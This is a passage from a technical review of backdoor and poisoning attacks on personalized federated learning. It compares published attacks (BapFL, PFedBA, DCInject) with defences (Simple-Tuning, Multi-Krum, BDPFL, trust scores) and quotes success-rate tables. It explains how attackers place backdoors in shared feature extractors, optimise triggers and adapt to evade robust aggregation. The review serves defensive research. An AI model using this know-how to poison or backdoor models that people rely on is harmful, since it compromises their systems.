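The server could train models only for groups that meet a minimum size. If up to f clients may be attackers, a group is guaranteed an honest majority only if it has more than 2f members, because the server can count members but cannot distinguish attackers from honest ones. With 20 attackers, the minimum is 41 members, so 100 clients could form at most two such groups. None of the eight honest groups of ten would get its own model.

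A lower minimum could be worse than none. If the server required 15 members, it would reject every honest group of ten but accept the captured group, because the attackers bring its size to 30. Minimum sizes work better when attackers are rare. With five attackers, a minimum of 11 guarantees an honest majority, and eight equal groups would meet it with almost 12 honest members each.

Merging groups also restores an honest majority. If the server merges three of the groups of ten, their 30 honest members outnumber the 20 attackers. But suppose one group needs a value of 0 and the other two need Δ. The honest average is then ⅔Δ, so the first group's error is ⅔Δ even if the server removes every attacker. The other two groups have an error of only ⅓Δ. Merging therefore causes the largest error for the group with the most unusual data, which has the most to gain from a model of its own.

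Trusted clients would let the server recognise an honest group without relying on its size. In EnCAgg, the server has at least two clients that it knows are honest, and it uses the distance between their gradients to decide how close together the members of a group should be. It then generates artificial gradients near the edge of the honest group, so that scattered honest updates are more likely to connect to the group.

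EnCAgg trains one shared model. Using the same approach for eight separate groups would require at least two trusted clients in each, or 16 in total. Trusted clients are hardest to arrange for a small group that nobody anticipated, and the same is true of the clean data that Li, Bao and colleagues need for every group.

### Letting clients leave a captured group

A client that can try several models on its own data can leave one that attackers have captured. IFCA already allows this, since clients choose a model again in every round. However, honest members will stay as long as the captured model performs even slightly better on their data than the alternatives.

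Suppose one group needs the value 0, another needs 10, and attackers have captured the first group's model. The second group's model is off by 10 for the first group's members, so attackers can push the captured model almost 10 away from 0 before those members would do better by switching. If each client also keeps a locally trained model that is typically off by 2, it has a reason to switch to that model once the captured one is off by more than about 2. Clients should therefore always have the option of using a local model, although they need data they did not train on to compare the models fairly.

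This protects small groups least when their members have few samples. The members' local models are poor, so attackers can do more damage before members benefit from leaving the group, and comparisons on so few examples are unreliable.

When honest clients leave a group, attackers also make up a larger share of those that stay. If half of the ten honest members switch to local training, 20 of the remaining 25 clients are attackers. If those five instead join the group whose clients need 10, their updates pull its model towards 0. That group then contains honest clients with different needs, even though no attacker has joined it.

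## Do backdoors survive personalization?

A client in a captured group can see its accuracy fall and switch to a local model, but a client cannot detect a backdoor this way because its own data do not contain the trigger.

Training on clean data corrects only the errors a model makes on those data, so personalization may not remove a backdoor, even though each client trains some or all of its model on data it knows to be clean.

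### What clean data cannot correct

Suppose a model predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂, where x₁ is an ordinary feature and x₂ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Attackers have raised b from 0 to 5. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for b is the prediction error times x₂. In clean data x₂ is always 0, so this gradient is also 0, and b stays at 5 however long the client fine-tunes.

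A small pull strength in Ditto doesn't prevent this either. Only the pull λ_D(v − w) acts on b in the private model, so if b starts at 0, it converges to 5 for any positive λ_D. With a learning rate of 0.1, b covers half the distance in about 69 steps if λ_D is 0.1, and in about 690 steps if λ_D is 0.01. In the mean-estimation examples, a weak pull passed on only a small part of an error in the shared model because the client's own readings pulled the other way, but here the client's data doesn't pull on b.

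A robust rule such as the median would stop this attack. Honest gradients for b are all 0, so the median across all clients is 0 as long as most clients are honest. In a real network, however, triggered and ordinary images use many of the same parameters. Honest gradients differ on those parameters, so attackers can disguise their gradients as honest ones. The overlap also helps the defender a little, because clean training may disturb the backdoor.

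### Private output layers against a simple attack

*Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reported the first broad test of whether personalization stops backdoors. Its 600 experiments covered six personalization methods and four kinds of trigger, on FEMNIST with 200 clients and CIFAR-10 with 100.

Four of the methods share the whole model: Ditto, fine-tuning, pFedMe (a relative of Ditto) and FedEM, in which each client mixes several shared models in its own proportions. The other two share only part of it. FedRep keeps each client's output layer private, and FedBN does the same with the batch-normalization layers, which rescale the signals that pass between the other layers.

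The attack was deliberately weak. A single malicious client took part in every tenth round and could change its data but not its training procedure. On CIFAR-10, it therefore sent one in every hundred updates, and poisoned images made up about 0.55% of all training data.

Backdoors spread easily when clients shared the whole model. With a trigger that blends a faint picture into the image, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 97.5% for a single shared model and 95.6% for Ditto. Both used ResNet-18, a fairly large network. Fine-tuning the whole model did not help. On a smaller network, the success rate was the same whether clients fine-tuned for 5 passes over their data or for 50.

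Partial sharing did much better. FedRep kept the success rate below 20% for the blended trigger and below 10% for the others. On ResNet-18, FedBN kept all four below 20% when clients had uneven data but gave no protection when their data was similar. Its protection seems to depend on the private layers differing between clients.

FedRep's shared extractor still learned the backdoor. When Qin and colleagues plotted the features of training images from several clients, most of the triggered images formed a single cluster. The private output layers had never learned to connect that cluster with the attacker's label.

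This suggested a simple defence called Simple-Tuning. After ordinary federated training, each client replaces its output layer with a randomly initialized one and trains only that layer on its own data. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with the blended trigger.

| Model | Before tuning | Old output layer trained further | Simple-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, one shared model | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
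| ResNet-18, Ditto | 95.6% | 95.7% | 47.1% |
| Small network, one shared model | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% |
| Small network, Ditto | 76.8% | 77.1% | 17.4% |

Simple-Tuning works because it reinitializes the output layer, as the toy example suggests. The old layer already links the trigger to the attacker's label, and training on clean images does not penalize that link. Simple-Tuning also raised clean accuracy by 1.6 to 4.6 points in three of these four cases and lowered it by one point in the other.

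On ResNet-18, these output layers still gave 47% of the triggered images the attacker's label, although they had never been trained on the trigger. The extractor must already have been producing features for those images that resembled the target class. An attacker who aimed for that resemblance might not need to influence the output layer.

### An attack on the shared extractor

*BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack based on this idea, which puts the backdoor entirely into the extractor so that triggered images get features like those of the target class. An honest client's output layer has learned from clean data to recognise that class, so it gives these images the attacker's label. Because the attacker cannot see the other clients' output layers, it also seeks features that many different layers would classify the same way.

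Qin and colleagues assumed that a private output layer is safe if it never learns to link the trigger to the target label. BapFL gets round this protection by using the link that the layer must learn in order to recognise the class.

The main tests used FedPer, which divides the network as FedRep does but trains both parts together. Two of the 50 clients were malicious, and they controlled their own training as well as their data. Once the model had reached good accuracy, both malicious clients took part in every round alongside three honest ones, so 4% of the clients sent 40% of each round's updates.

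BapFL's success rate was 94.21% on MNIST, 80.93% on Fashion-MNIST and 58.89% on CIFAR-10, with almost no effect on clean accuracy. The attackers' heavy participation does not by itself explain these rates, because in the same setting on MNIST, attackers who only poisoned their data reached 14.4%, and those who also enlarged their updates reached 37.2%. A single BapFL attacker, sending one update in five, still reached 89.7% on MNIST and 53.5% on CIFAR-10.

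The BapFL attack remained effective when the attackers joined every eighth round, but lost much of its strength when they joined every sixteenth. When they joined every sixteenth round but enlarged their updates, its success rate still reached 83.6% on MNIST and 46.3% on CIFAR-10.

Differences between honest clients' data gave some protection. The table shows BapFL's success rate for three values of the Dirichlet parameter, with the most uneven data first.

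| Dirichlet parameter | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.8% | 35.6% | 18.3% |
| 0.5 | 94.2% | 80.9% | 58.9% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 68.3% |

Heterogeneity makes robust aggregation harder, but here it makes the clients' output layers harder to fool all at once. Part of the effect may simply be that, with very uneven data, many clients have few or no images of the target class, and an output layer that rarely predicts a class is hard to push towards it.

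Ye and colleagues then tried six defences on MNIST. The table compares BapFL with the attack that only poisons data.

| Defence | Data poisoning only | BapFL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 94.2% |
| Clipping, strictest setting | 6.6% | 46.1% |
| Median | 6.7% | 46.8% |
| Trimmed mean, strictest setting | 6.9% | 52.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.5% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 11.8% | 94.6% |
| Simple-Tuning | 5.1% | 88.7% |

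With five updates per round, the strictest trimmed mean keeps only the middle value, so it should equal the median. The six-point gap between their results suggests how much these results vary by chance.

Simple-Tuning still worked against the kind of attack it was designed for, but it hardly affected BapFL, because a new output layer also learns to recognise the target class. Multi-Krum did best, though it was given the number of attackers. When the attackers adapted to it by keeping their poisoned extractor close to one trained on clean data, their success rate rose from 9.2% to 70.6%. This is one of the few direct tests of an adaptive attacker in this literature.

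### Triggers that adapt to the model

BapFL uses a fixed trigger and changes how the attacker trains. In PFedBA, the attack introduced in *Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024), the attackers also repeatedly refine the trigger so that learning the backdoor changes the model in nearly the same way as learning the ordinary task.

Clean data had no effect on the backdoor in the toy example, but it can strengthen a PFedBA backdoor, because fine-tuning on clean data moves a client's model in a direction that also suits the trigger. Keeping the clean and backdoor tasks close also makes the attackers' updates look more like honest ones.

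The tests covered ten personalization methods, eight that share the whole model and two that share part of it. By default, 10 of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked 10 clients at random each round. The tasks were Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and N-BaIoT, in which the model detects attacks in the network traffic of household devices. The table compares PFedBA with an attack in which malicious clients train on a fixed trigger.

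| Task | Attack | Fine-tuning | Ditto | FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fixed trigger | 49.6% | 38.6% | 29.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PFedBA | 97.4% | 94.6% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed trigger | 43.7% | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PFedBA | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fixed trigger | 82.0% | 87.5% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | PFedBA | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| N-BaIoT | Fixed trigger | 92.7% | 95.9% | 61.0% |
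| N-BaIoT | PFedBA | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(On Fashion-MNIST, the measure is about 10% even without an attack, probably because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class.)

PFedBA exceeded 80% for all ten methods on all four tasks. The fixed-trigger results undermine the earlier optimism just as much. FedRep did better than Ditto on Fashion-MNIST and N-BaIoT, but they were nearly equal on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Private output layers thus lost much of their advantage even against a fixed trigger when attackers sent about a tenth of the updates instead of a hundredth. The two studies also used different networks and triggers, so the attackers' share may not be the only cause.

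The FedBN results are hard to interpret because, under the PFedBA attack, they match those for fine-tuning to the decimal on both CIFAR tasks, in both clean accuracy and attack success rate. Two different methods would rarely agree so closely, so these figures add little evidence about private batch-normalization layers.

Combining private output layers with a robust rule helped against the fixed trigger. On CIFAR-10, the trigger's success rate against FedRep fell from 59.8% to 11.2% with Multi-Krum and to 15.4% with the trimmed mean. PFedBA's success rates against the same combinations were 99.2% and 97.9%. Lyu and colleagues also tested DnC and FLAME. Across the four rules, the ten methods and three of the tasks, PFedBA's success rate never fell below 73.8%.

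Client-side defences did not remove the backdoor either. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger and then make the model forget it. On Fashion-MNIST, the PFedBA attack still had a success rate of 77.3% against FedRep and 74.7% against Ditto after this defence was applied. With Neural Attention Distillation, another repair method, the rates were 85.4% and 88.4%.

PFedBA achieved these results without information about which defences the server or the clients used. Its success rate stayed above 70% on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with only 5% malicious clients, with or without a defence on the server. Uneven data had weakened BapFL but gave no comparable protection against PFedBA, whose success rate exceeded 80% at every degree of unevenness when there was no defence.

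An optimised trigger is arguably not a backdoor. An attacker who searches for a pattern that misleads the current model could find one that also fools a model nobody has poisoned, and personalization is unlikely to remove a weakness that poisoning didn't create. Measuring how much of the attack's success comes from such a weakness would require testing the finished trigger on models trained without attackers.

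The experiments show that an attacker must do more than find a misleading pattern. When Lyu and colleagues stopped matching the backdoor's gradients to those of the ordinary task, the attack's success rate with FedRep on Fashion-MNIST fell below 27% against the DnC and FLAME defences, compared with at least 87% for the full attack.

### How much a clever trigger adds

Two later attacks are designed to affect features every client needs. Bad-PFL (2025) uses natural features of the target class as triggers. In *DCInject* (2026), Birhan, Wesego and colleagues alter an image's overall brightness and broad patterns, which they expect personalization to leave in place.

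They compared both attacks with an ordinary patch, using FedBN and a ResNet-10. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and a tenth of the clients again took part in each round. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB of traffic signs.

| Task | Ordinary patch | Bad-PFL | DCInject, adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
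| SVHN | 97.8% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| GTSRB | 94.8% | 99.2% | 100% |

DCInject improves little on the patch, and on CIFAR-100 it did worse than Bad-PFL. The patch itself succeeded against FedBN more than 90% of the time, whereas in Qin and colleagues' tests on uneven data, FedBN kept the success rate of every trigger below 20% on a similar network. The most obvious difference between the tests is again the number of attackers. If this explains the gap, FedBN slows the spread of a backdoor rather than blocking it.

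The new trigger's advantage over the patch grows once clients try to repair their models. Birhan and colleagues applied I-BAU, a method that trains a model to unlearn a backdoor, for 20 rounds on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-10, the patch's success rate fell from 98.1% to 9.5%, but adaptive DCInject's fell only from 99.1% to 66.4%. With VGG-16, the patch still succeeded 58.6% of the time after the repair, and adaptive DCInject 90.3%. They also tried a defence designed for this type of trigger. It reconstructs each image to suppress the trigger's artefacts, but the attack still succeeded 84.7% of the time.

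These tests do not show how DCInject would fare against private output layers, because the main comparison used only FedBN.

### A defence made for personalized models

*BDPFL* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for clients that keep private models. Each client trains one model that it exchanges with the server and another that it keeps. As in Ditto, the private model learns from the shared one, but it does so through distillation, imitating the shared model's behaviour on the client's own images.

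Ditto pulls every parameter towards its shared value, including those that only the backdoor trigger uses, whereas distillation passes on only the shared model's behaviour on clean images. In the toy example, x₂ is 0 in every clean image, so b does not affect either model's predictions, and a private model that starts at b = 0 stays there.

Ordinary distillation may still pass on a backdoor that overlaps with useful features, so BDPFL also compares heatmaps of the parts of an image that most influence a prediction at each layer. A backdoored model may rely mostly on the trigger, and Zhu and colleagues expect that matching the heatmaps will correct this. They give deeper layers less weight because they consider backdoors more likely to spread there. They say the lower weights apply when the private model learns from the shared one, but their formula puts them in the shared model's loss.

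The reported results are much better than those of earlier defences.

| Task | BapFL, no defence | BapFL, BDPFL | PFedBA, no defence | PFedBA, BDPFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.2% | 2.1% | 98.7% | 3.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.7% | 1.5% | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.9% | 1.3% | 100% | 6.2% |

Clean accuracy rose in five of the six comparisons and fell by 0.1 points in the other. BDPFL also reduced the success rates of three older attacks to between 1.5% and 4.6%, compared with 5.1% to 8.9% under Multi-Krum.

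These results do not establish that BDPFL would withstand an adaptive attacker. BapFL and PFedBA both predate it, so neither was designed to evade its two models or its heatmaps. Multi-Krum also looked effective against BapFL until the attackers adapted. The heatmaps are the most doubtful part of BDPFL, because they should work best against a trigger that covers a small area, and DCInject's trigger changes the whole image.

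### Knowledge, sharing and clean data

Qin and colleagues chose an attacker who can only alter data because they consider this the more practical threat. That assumption fits a hospital where someone has tampered with a scanner but the training software is intact. A malicious participant, however, runs the training software and must know which layers to send. It also receives the shared layers in every round, so it can measure how well a trigger works on them. A defender who can't be sure that clients' software is intact should therefore assume that attackers know the personalization scheme.

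Sharing fewer layers limits what such an attacker can reach. Ye and colleagues tested an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10, varying the number of shared layers from 4 to 10. Going from seven shared layers to six reduced the success of the simpler attacks by more than 40% and lowered accuracy by about one point. BapFL's success rate was still 58.9% with six shared layers. Sharing even fewer layers also defended against BapFL, but accuracy dropped considerably.

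Qin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning failed partly because each client had too few clean examples. Their test does not show whether this is right, because going from 5 passes to 50 only repeats the same examples. More clean examples could help by disturbing features that the trigger shares with ordinary images. They would not help in the toy example, where b stays at 5 however many are added. They might make BapFL more effective, because an output layer that recognises the target class more reliably will also assign triggered images to it more reliably.

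A client with plenty of data can protect itself more reliably by training more of the network privately, because attackers cannot reach the layers it trains from scratch on its own data. A client with only a few dozen images depends on the shared layers for most of its accuracy, so it has to accept any backdoor they contain.

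## Can a client tell whether collaboration is helping it?

A client with little data may have to accept whatever the shared layers contain, but it can often choose how much to rely on other clients. To choose well, it needs to know whether collaborating with them makes its own model better or worse.

### Settings that depend on hidden facts

Every scheme has at least one setting whose best value depends on facts that honest participants cannot observe directly. Attackers can also distort the evidence that honest participants have.

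| Setting | Facts behind it | Who needs to know them | How attackers can distort them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of updates a robust rule discards | Number of attackers, f | Server | Behave honestly until the server has fixed the number |
| Pull strength λ_D | Honest spread and strength of the attack | Each client | Make honest clients look more alike or more different |
| Collaboration level λ | κ, honest spread, and the client's distance from the others | Each client | Send values that make the client look typical or unusual |
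| Radius for grouping gradients | Noise, separation Δ, and the group's share of clients | Each client | Send gradients that lie between the groups |
| Number of groups, K | How many kinds of honest client there are | Server | Pose as another group |

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what happens when a rule is built to withstand f̂ attackers but the actual number, f, is different. If f̂ is too low, the damage can be unlimited. Suppose the server discards the five highest and five lowest of 100 reports, but six attackers each report a million. One false report survives among the remaining 90 and shifts the average by about 11,000.

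If f̂, the server's estimate of the number of attackers, is too high, the rule still works, but its robustness coefficient κ cannot be below f̂/(N − f − f̂). With 100 clients and 5 attackers, this limit is 0.056 for a correct estimate and 0.27 for an estimate of 20. When the number of attackers is uncertain, the server should therefore use a high estimate, although the extra caution hurts honest clients with unusual data.

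A wrong estimate of the honest spread can lead a client to set its pull strength too high or too low. In the earlier Ditto example, 100 clients have 25 readings each. The variance of a client's own mean and the honest spread are both 4, and the best pull strength without attackers is 1. Li and colleagues treat the spread as a known constant. A client that had to estimate it might take the variance of all the reported means and subtract 4 for noise.

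Ten attackers could then report values 20 above and below the centre, which would raise the estimated spread to about 43 and lower λ_D to 0.09. Honest clients would almost stop collaborating. If 40 attackers reported the exact centre, the estimate would fall to 0.8 and λ_D would rise to 5, so each client would put a weight of 83% on the shared average. The attackers could then begin their real attack. Measuring the spread by the interquartile range would resist the first trick but make the second one easier.

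A known problem for systems that track clients' behaviour is that an attacker may behave well to gain trust and attack later (*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, 2025). *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (2025) tested this attack on trust systems for networked devices, outside federated learning. Detection scores stayed between 0.8 and 1 for 25 episodes, then collapsed without warning when the attackers became active.

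### How Ditto's clients chose their pull strength

Li and colleagues describe in unusual detail how clients might tune a personalized model under attack. In their experiments, each client used 72% of its data for training, 8% for validation and 20% for testing. It tried several values of λ_D and chose the one that performed best on its own validation data. Attackers had no vote in that choice, and their own λ_D did not affect the false updates they sent.

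The values on offer depended on whether the attack was strong:

- Under a strong attack, clients with more than five validation samples generally chose from 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Clients with fewer than four used 0.1.
- Otherwise, the list was 0.1, 1 and 2, and clients with fewer than four samples used 1.

Li and colleagues assumed that clients could tell which case applied. They called an attack strong if the attackers enlarged their updates more than tenfold in model replacement, or made up more than half of all clients in the other attacks. A Ditto client receives only the shared model, so it can see neither the size of the attackers' updates nor their share of the clients. Even the server would struggle to recognise that half of its clients had random labels.

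The assumption matters most for clients with the least validation data, since they make no comparison of their own. In the mean-estimation model, lowering λ_D from 1 to 0.1 reduces the weight on the shared average from 1/2 to 1/11. A client that mistakes a strong attack for a weak one, and so uses 1 instead of 0.1, takes in 5.5 times as much of the average's error.

Li and colleagues compared the clients' choices with the single λ_D that worked best for the whole federation, judged only on honest clients' validation data. A real server could not choose λ_D this way without knowing which clients were honest.

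| Task | Attack | Local training | Clients' own λ_D | Best single λ_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | None | 62.8% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| FEMNIST | 50% random updates | 62.7% | 70.0% | 74.3% |
| FEMNIST | 20% model replacement | 62.0% | 61.3% | 65.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80% label poisoning | 87.9% | 90.7% | 92.5% |

Over all 50 test settings, the clients' own choices scored only about half a point below the single value on average, and sometimes scored above it. But under 20% model replacement on FEMNIST, the choice determined whether joining helped. The best value scored three points above local training, while the clients' own values scored slightly below it.

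None of the lists included 0, so a client could not choose local training even if that would have scored better. Adding 0 would be easy, but the client would still need enough data to recognise when to use it.

The tests also did not include attackers who changed their behaviour after clients had chosen. Li and colleagues found a related problem with timing. A server could stop training the shared model before attackers corrupted it, and clients could then fine-tune that version. However, the server could not use the training loss or the validation accuracy over all clients to decide when to stop, because it could not identify the honest clients.

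### What 25 examples can show

Suppose a client has 25 validation examples and its model has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of its measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2/25) = 0.08, so a measured accuracy of 72% or 88% would not be unusual.

The client can do better by testing two models on the same examples, since an example that is hard for both then affects both scores. Suppose collaboration raises true accuracy from 80% to 84% by correcting the local model's answer on 8% of examples and spoiling it on 4%. The standard error of the difference is then

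√((0.08 + 0.04 − 0.04²)/25) ≈ 0.069,

compared with about 0.11 if the client tested the models on separate examples. The uncertainty is still larger than the four-point gain. The better model scores higher on the 25 examples only 61% of the time. The two models tie 21% of the time, and the worse one wins the other 18%.

For the gain to equal two standard errors, the client would need about 300 validation examples. If it set aside 8% of its data for validation, as in the Ditto tests, it would need about 3,700 examples in total. *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (Kuo, Thaker and colleagues, 2022) lists an average of 203 examples per FEMNIST client and 19 per Reddit user. Setting aside 8% would give the average FEMNIST client about 16 validation examples and the average Reddit user one or two.

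Trying more settings makes the best score less trustworthy. If three settings are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard error of eight points, the best score will be nearly seven points too high on average. Testing all three on the same examples reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

The clients that most need collaboration are therefore the least able to check whether it is helping them. In the mean-estimation example, a client with 2,500 readings could measure its own performance accurately, but Ditto reduced its error by only 1%.

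Validation still detects severe damage. If an attack cuts accuracy from 80% to 30%, a client with 25 validation examples sees its score fall from about 20 correct to about seven or eight. An attacker who wants honest clients to stay would do better to reduce each client's accuracy by only a few points. Validation on clean data cannot reveal a backdoor.

### Pooling the evidence

If 100 clients with 25 examples each combined their results, the standard error of the average difference would fall to about 0.7 points, and a four-point gain would be easy to detect. Kuo and colleagues found a similar benefit from evaluating on more clients in tests without attackers. When a server tuned one set of training settings for everyone but evaluated those settings on only a few clients, the median error rose by up to 8% on CIFAR-10 and up to 2% on three other tasks. Evaluating on about 100 clients removed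 most of this increase.

However, attackers can join the evaluation. Suppose 90 honest clients see an average gain of four points and 10 attackers each report a loss of 100 points. The average across all 100 clients is then a loss of 6.4 points, so the server rejects a setting that helps honest clients.

Giving each client one vote limits the damage. With the probabilities above, about 55 of the 90 honest clients would vote for the better model, 17 would vote against it, and 18 would see a tie. If the ten attackers also voted against it, the better model would still win by about 55 votes to 27. About 30 of the 100 clients would have to be attackers to tie the vote.

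*DP-Hype* (2025) describes a way for clients to vote on training settings without revealing their votes. It acknowledges that malicious clients can vote at random or refuse to support good settings. Unless the system checks that votes have the right form, a single client could have unbounded influence. The paper argues that hidden votes prevent attackers from coordinating, but attackers can agree on their votes beforehand. It also argues that each malicious client matters less as the federation grows, which is true if the number of attackers stays fixed but not if it grows in proportion to the federation.

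Even if every client votes honestly, the result may be wrong for a particular client. Kuo and colleagues found many settings on CIFAR-10 and Reddit that worked extremely well for a few clients but badly overall. A setting that clearly helps most clients might also hurt one whose data differ from the majority's. Evaluating on public data would keep attackers out, and Kuo and colleagues found such data useful for tuning, but the result can still be wrong for that client if the public data resemble the majority's.

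### Trust scores

A client or server can decide how far to trust each participant instead of choosing one level of collaboration for everyone. Two methods score updates on trusted data, which avoids the need to know f. The method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) requires only an honest server with a trustworthy dataset and one honest client. The method of Molodtsov and colleagues likewise requires only one client known to be honest. But the trusted examples may not represent a particular client's data, and a client that uses its own examples instead again has only a small sample.

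An honest update computed from a small batch can raise the loss by chance, so judging clients on a single round is unreliable. Scoring them over several rounds is more reliable, but it lets attackers build up a good reputation before they attack. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), the server tracks each client's reputation with a moving average that gives 90% weight to the past. Attackers made up 20% of clients and began reversing their gradients in round 10. Their reputations fell from 1 to below 0.3 by round 30. Some attackers briefly raised their reputations by sending honest updates around rounds 40 to 50, but the slow-moving average limited the gain.

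The same slowness helps an attacker with a clean record. Even if every new update scored zero, a reputation of 1 would take 12 rounds to fall below 0.3. Molodtsov and colleagues' method limits this risk by ignoring any update that raises the loss in the current round, whatever the sender's record.

Attackers can try to satisfy whatever rule the server uses to reward clients. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) gives the example of a server that prefers small updates. An attacker could use a very low learning rate to insert a backdoor, and the server would choose the attacker over honest clients.

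The rule in *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* has a better built-in safeguard. Client i compares each reported gradient g_k with its own gradient g_i and computes

r_ik = max{0, 1 − ‖g_k − g_i‖²/‖g_i‖²}.

It gives g_k no weight if r_ik is zero, and more weight as the two gradients become more similar. An earlier method needed an upper limit on the differences between clients before training began, but here the client measures these differences during training.

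If the client knows its true gradient g_i and applies this test to the same vectors it uses for training, every accepted vector points at least partly in the direction of g_i. Small enough steps along the combined gradient therefore reduce the client's loss, even if attackers sent all the other vectors. As the client approaches its best model, g_i shrinks and the client accepts fewer gradients, so it gradually returns to training alone.

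With 25 examples, however, the client's estimate of g_i is noisy. Attackers who can predict or observe that estimate could send it back and reinforce its errors, which would cancel the benefit of collaboration. The rule also gives more weight to clients with less noisy gradients, and one way to estimate the noise is from each client's batch size. If clients report their own batch sizes, an attacker can gain weight by claiming a very large one.

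### Cautious settings and local training

A client may not need to estimate the best collaboration level, λ. In the mean-estimation formula, any λ below twice the best value beats local training, because the benefit grows with λ and the harm with λ². In the earlier example with 600 clients, a fixed λ of 0.3 gives an expected squared error of 5.9 without attackers, 6.2 with 100 attackers and 6.6 with 150, compared with 11.3 for local training. If the robust rule's κ is six times the minimum, the error with 100 attackers is 7.9.

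These figures apply to a typical client and a robust rule. Unusual clients and those with plenty of data need a lower level.

No published test seems to cover attackers who deliberately mislead clients about λ or λ_D. The nearest recent work, *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025), studies how honest clients' ordinary training settings affect backdoors in a single shared model.

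One backdoor attack that Lachnit and Karame examined, A3FL, adapts its trigger to the expected movement of the shared model. In the original tests of A3FL, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. Keeping the rate constant lowered the backdoor's success after the attack by about 42% and ordinary accuracy by up to 9.7%. Better-chosen settings reduced the success rate by up to 20.9 points while lowering ordinary accuracy by 2.9 points. Attackers could adapt their own settings in response, but careful choices by honest clients limited how much the attackers gained.

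A client would not find these settings by comparing models on clean data, because the comparison would show the loss of 2.9 points but no benefit to offset it. The server or the designers would have to choose the settings in advance, after testing them against simulated backdoors.

A client that keeps a local model can fall back on it if collaboration hurts. This is useful even without attackers, since *Whom to Trust?* (2025) reports that most personalized methods fail to beat local training. But the client still has to decide when to switch. In the case with 25 validation examples, suppose it uses the local model unless the collaborative one gets at least four more answers right, a margin of about two standard errors. It would then accept the four-percentage-point improvement only 7% of the time. If it instead collaborates by default and requires the same margin before switching to the local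 model, it will usually miss a four-percentage-point loss.

Whether a client should default to its local model or to collaboration depends on which risk matters more. The local model protects it from most attacks, but the client loses any gains from collaboration that it cannot measure. Collaborating by default keeps those gains, and validation will reveal a collapse in performance but probably not a small loss or a backdoor.

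### Rules that adapt without knowing who is honest

Another approach limits in advance how far collaboration can move a client's model, so the client does not have to detect an attack. Duan and Wang's method does this with an unsquared penalty, but for regression its guarantee weakens when a client's inputs vary little in some directions. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the bound is about d² times larger.

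Kim (2026), in *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds*, avoids this problem by measuring the distance between two models through their predictions. Each private model θ minimises its own loss plus

r · √((1/m) Σᵢ (xᵢᵀθ − xᵢᵀw)²),

where the xᵢ are the client's own inputs and w is the shared model. For noise of known size, Kim sets r in proportion to √(d/m), so the client needs only the number of inputs d and its number of samples m. With squared loss, the private model's predictions on those inputs can then differ from the local model's by at most r in root-mean-square terms, wherever attackers put w.

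Kim proves that prediction error shrinks at the same rate as for local training, up to logarithmic factors, even when clients have nothing in common. When most clients are similar and their inputs vary in comparable ways, the error can be much lower. The theory covers linear regression and related models such as logistic regression, but not neural networks.

Even with the same rate, a client can still lose by collaborating. In the mean-estimation example, when the limit r is 2, attackers who control w can raise a client's expected squared error from 4 to 8. A smaller r would reduce both this damage and the possible gain. Kim suggests either fixing the constant in r for a chosen confidence level or tuning it by cross-validation. Fixing it would be safer for a client with few examples.

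Guarantees of this kind also exist for shared representations. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (2023) gives a method for linear models that adapts to whether combining clients' data helps. The method is proven to beat local training only when the share of outliers is far below r^(−3/2), where r is now the number of shared features. That limit is one in eight for four features and about one in 500 for 64.

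Kim's guarantee covers predictions on the client's own inputs, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor. In the earlier backdoor example, the trigger's weight b doesn't affect the client's loss or this penalty on clean inputs. Kim's implementation represents the private model as the shared model plus a correction, so if the correction to b starts at 0, the private model keeps whatever value attackers gave b in the shared model.
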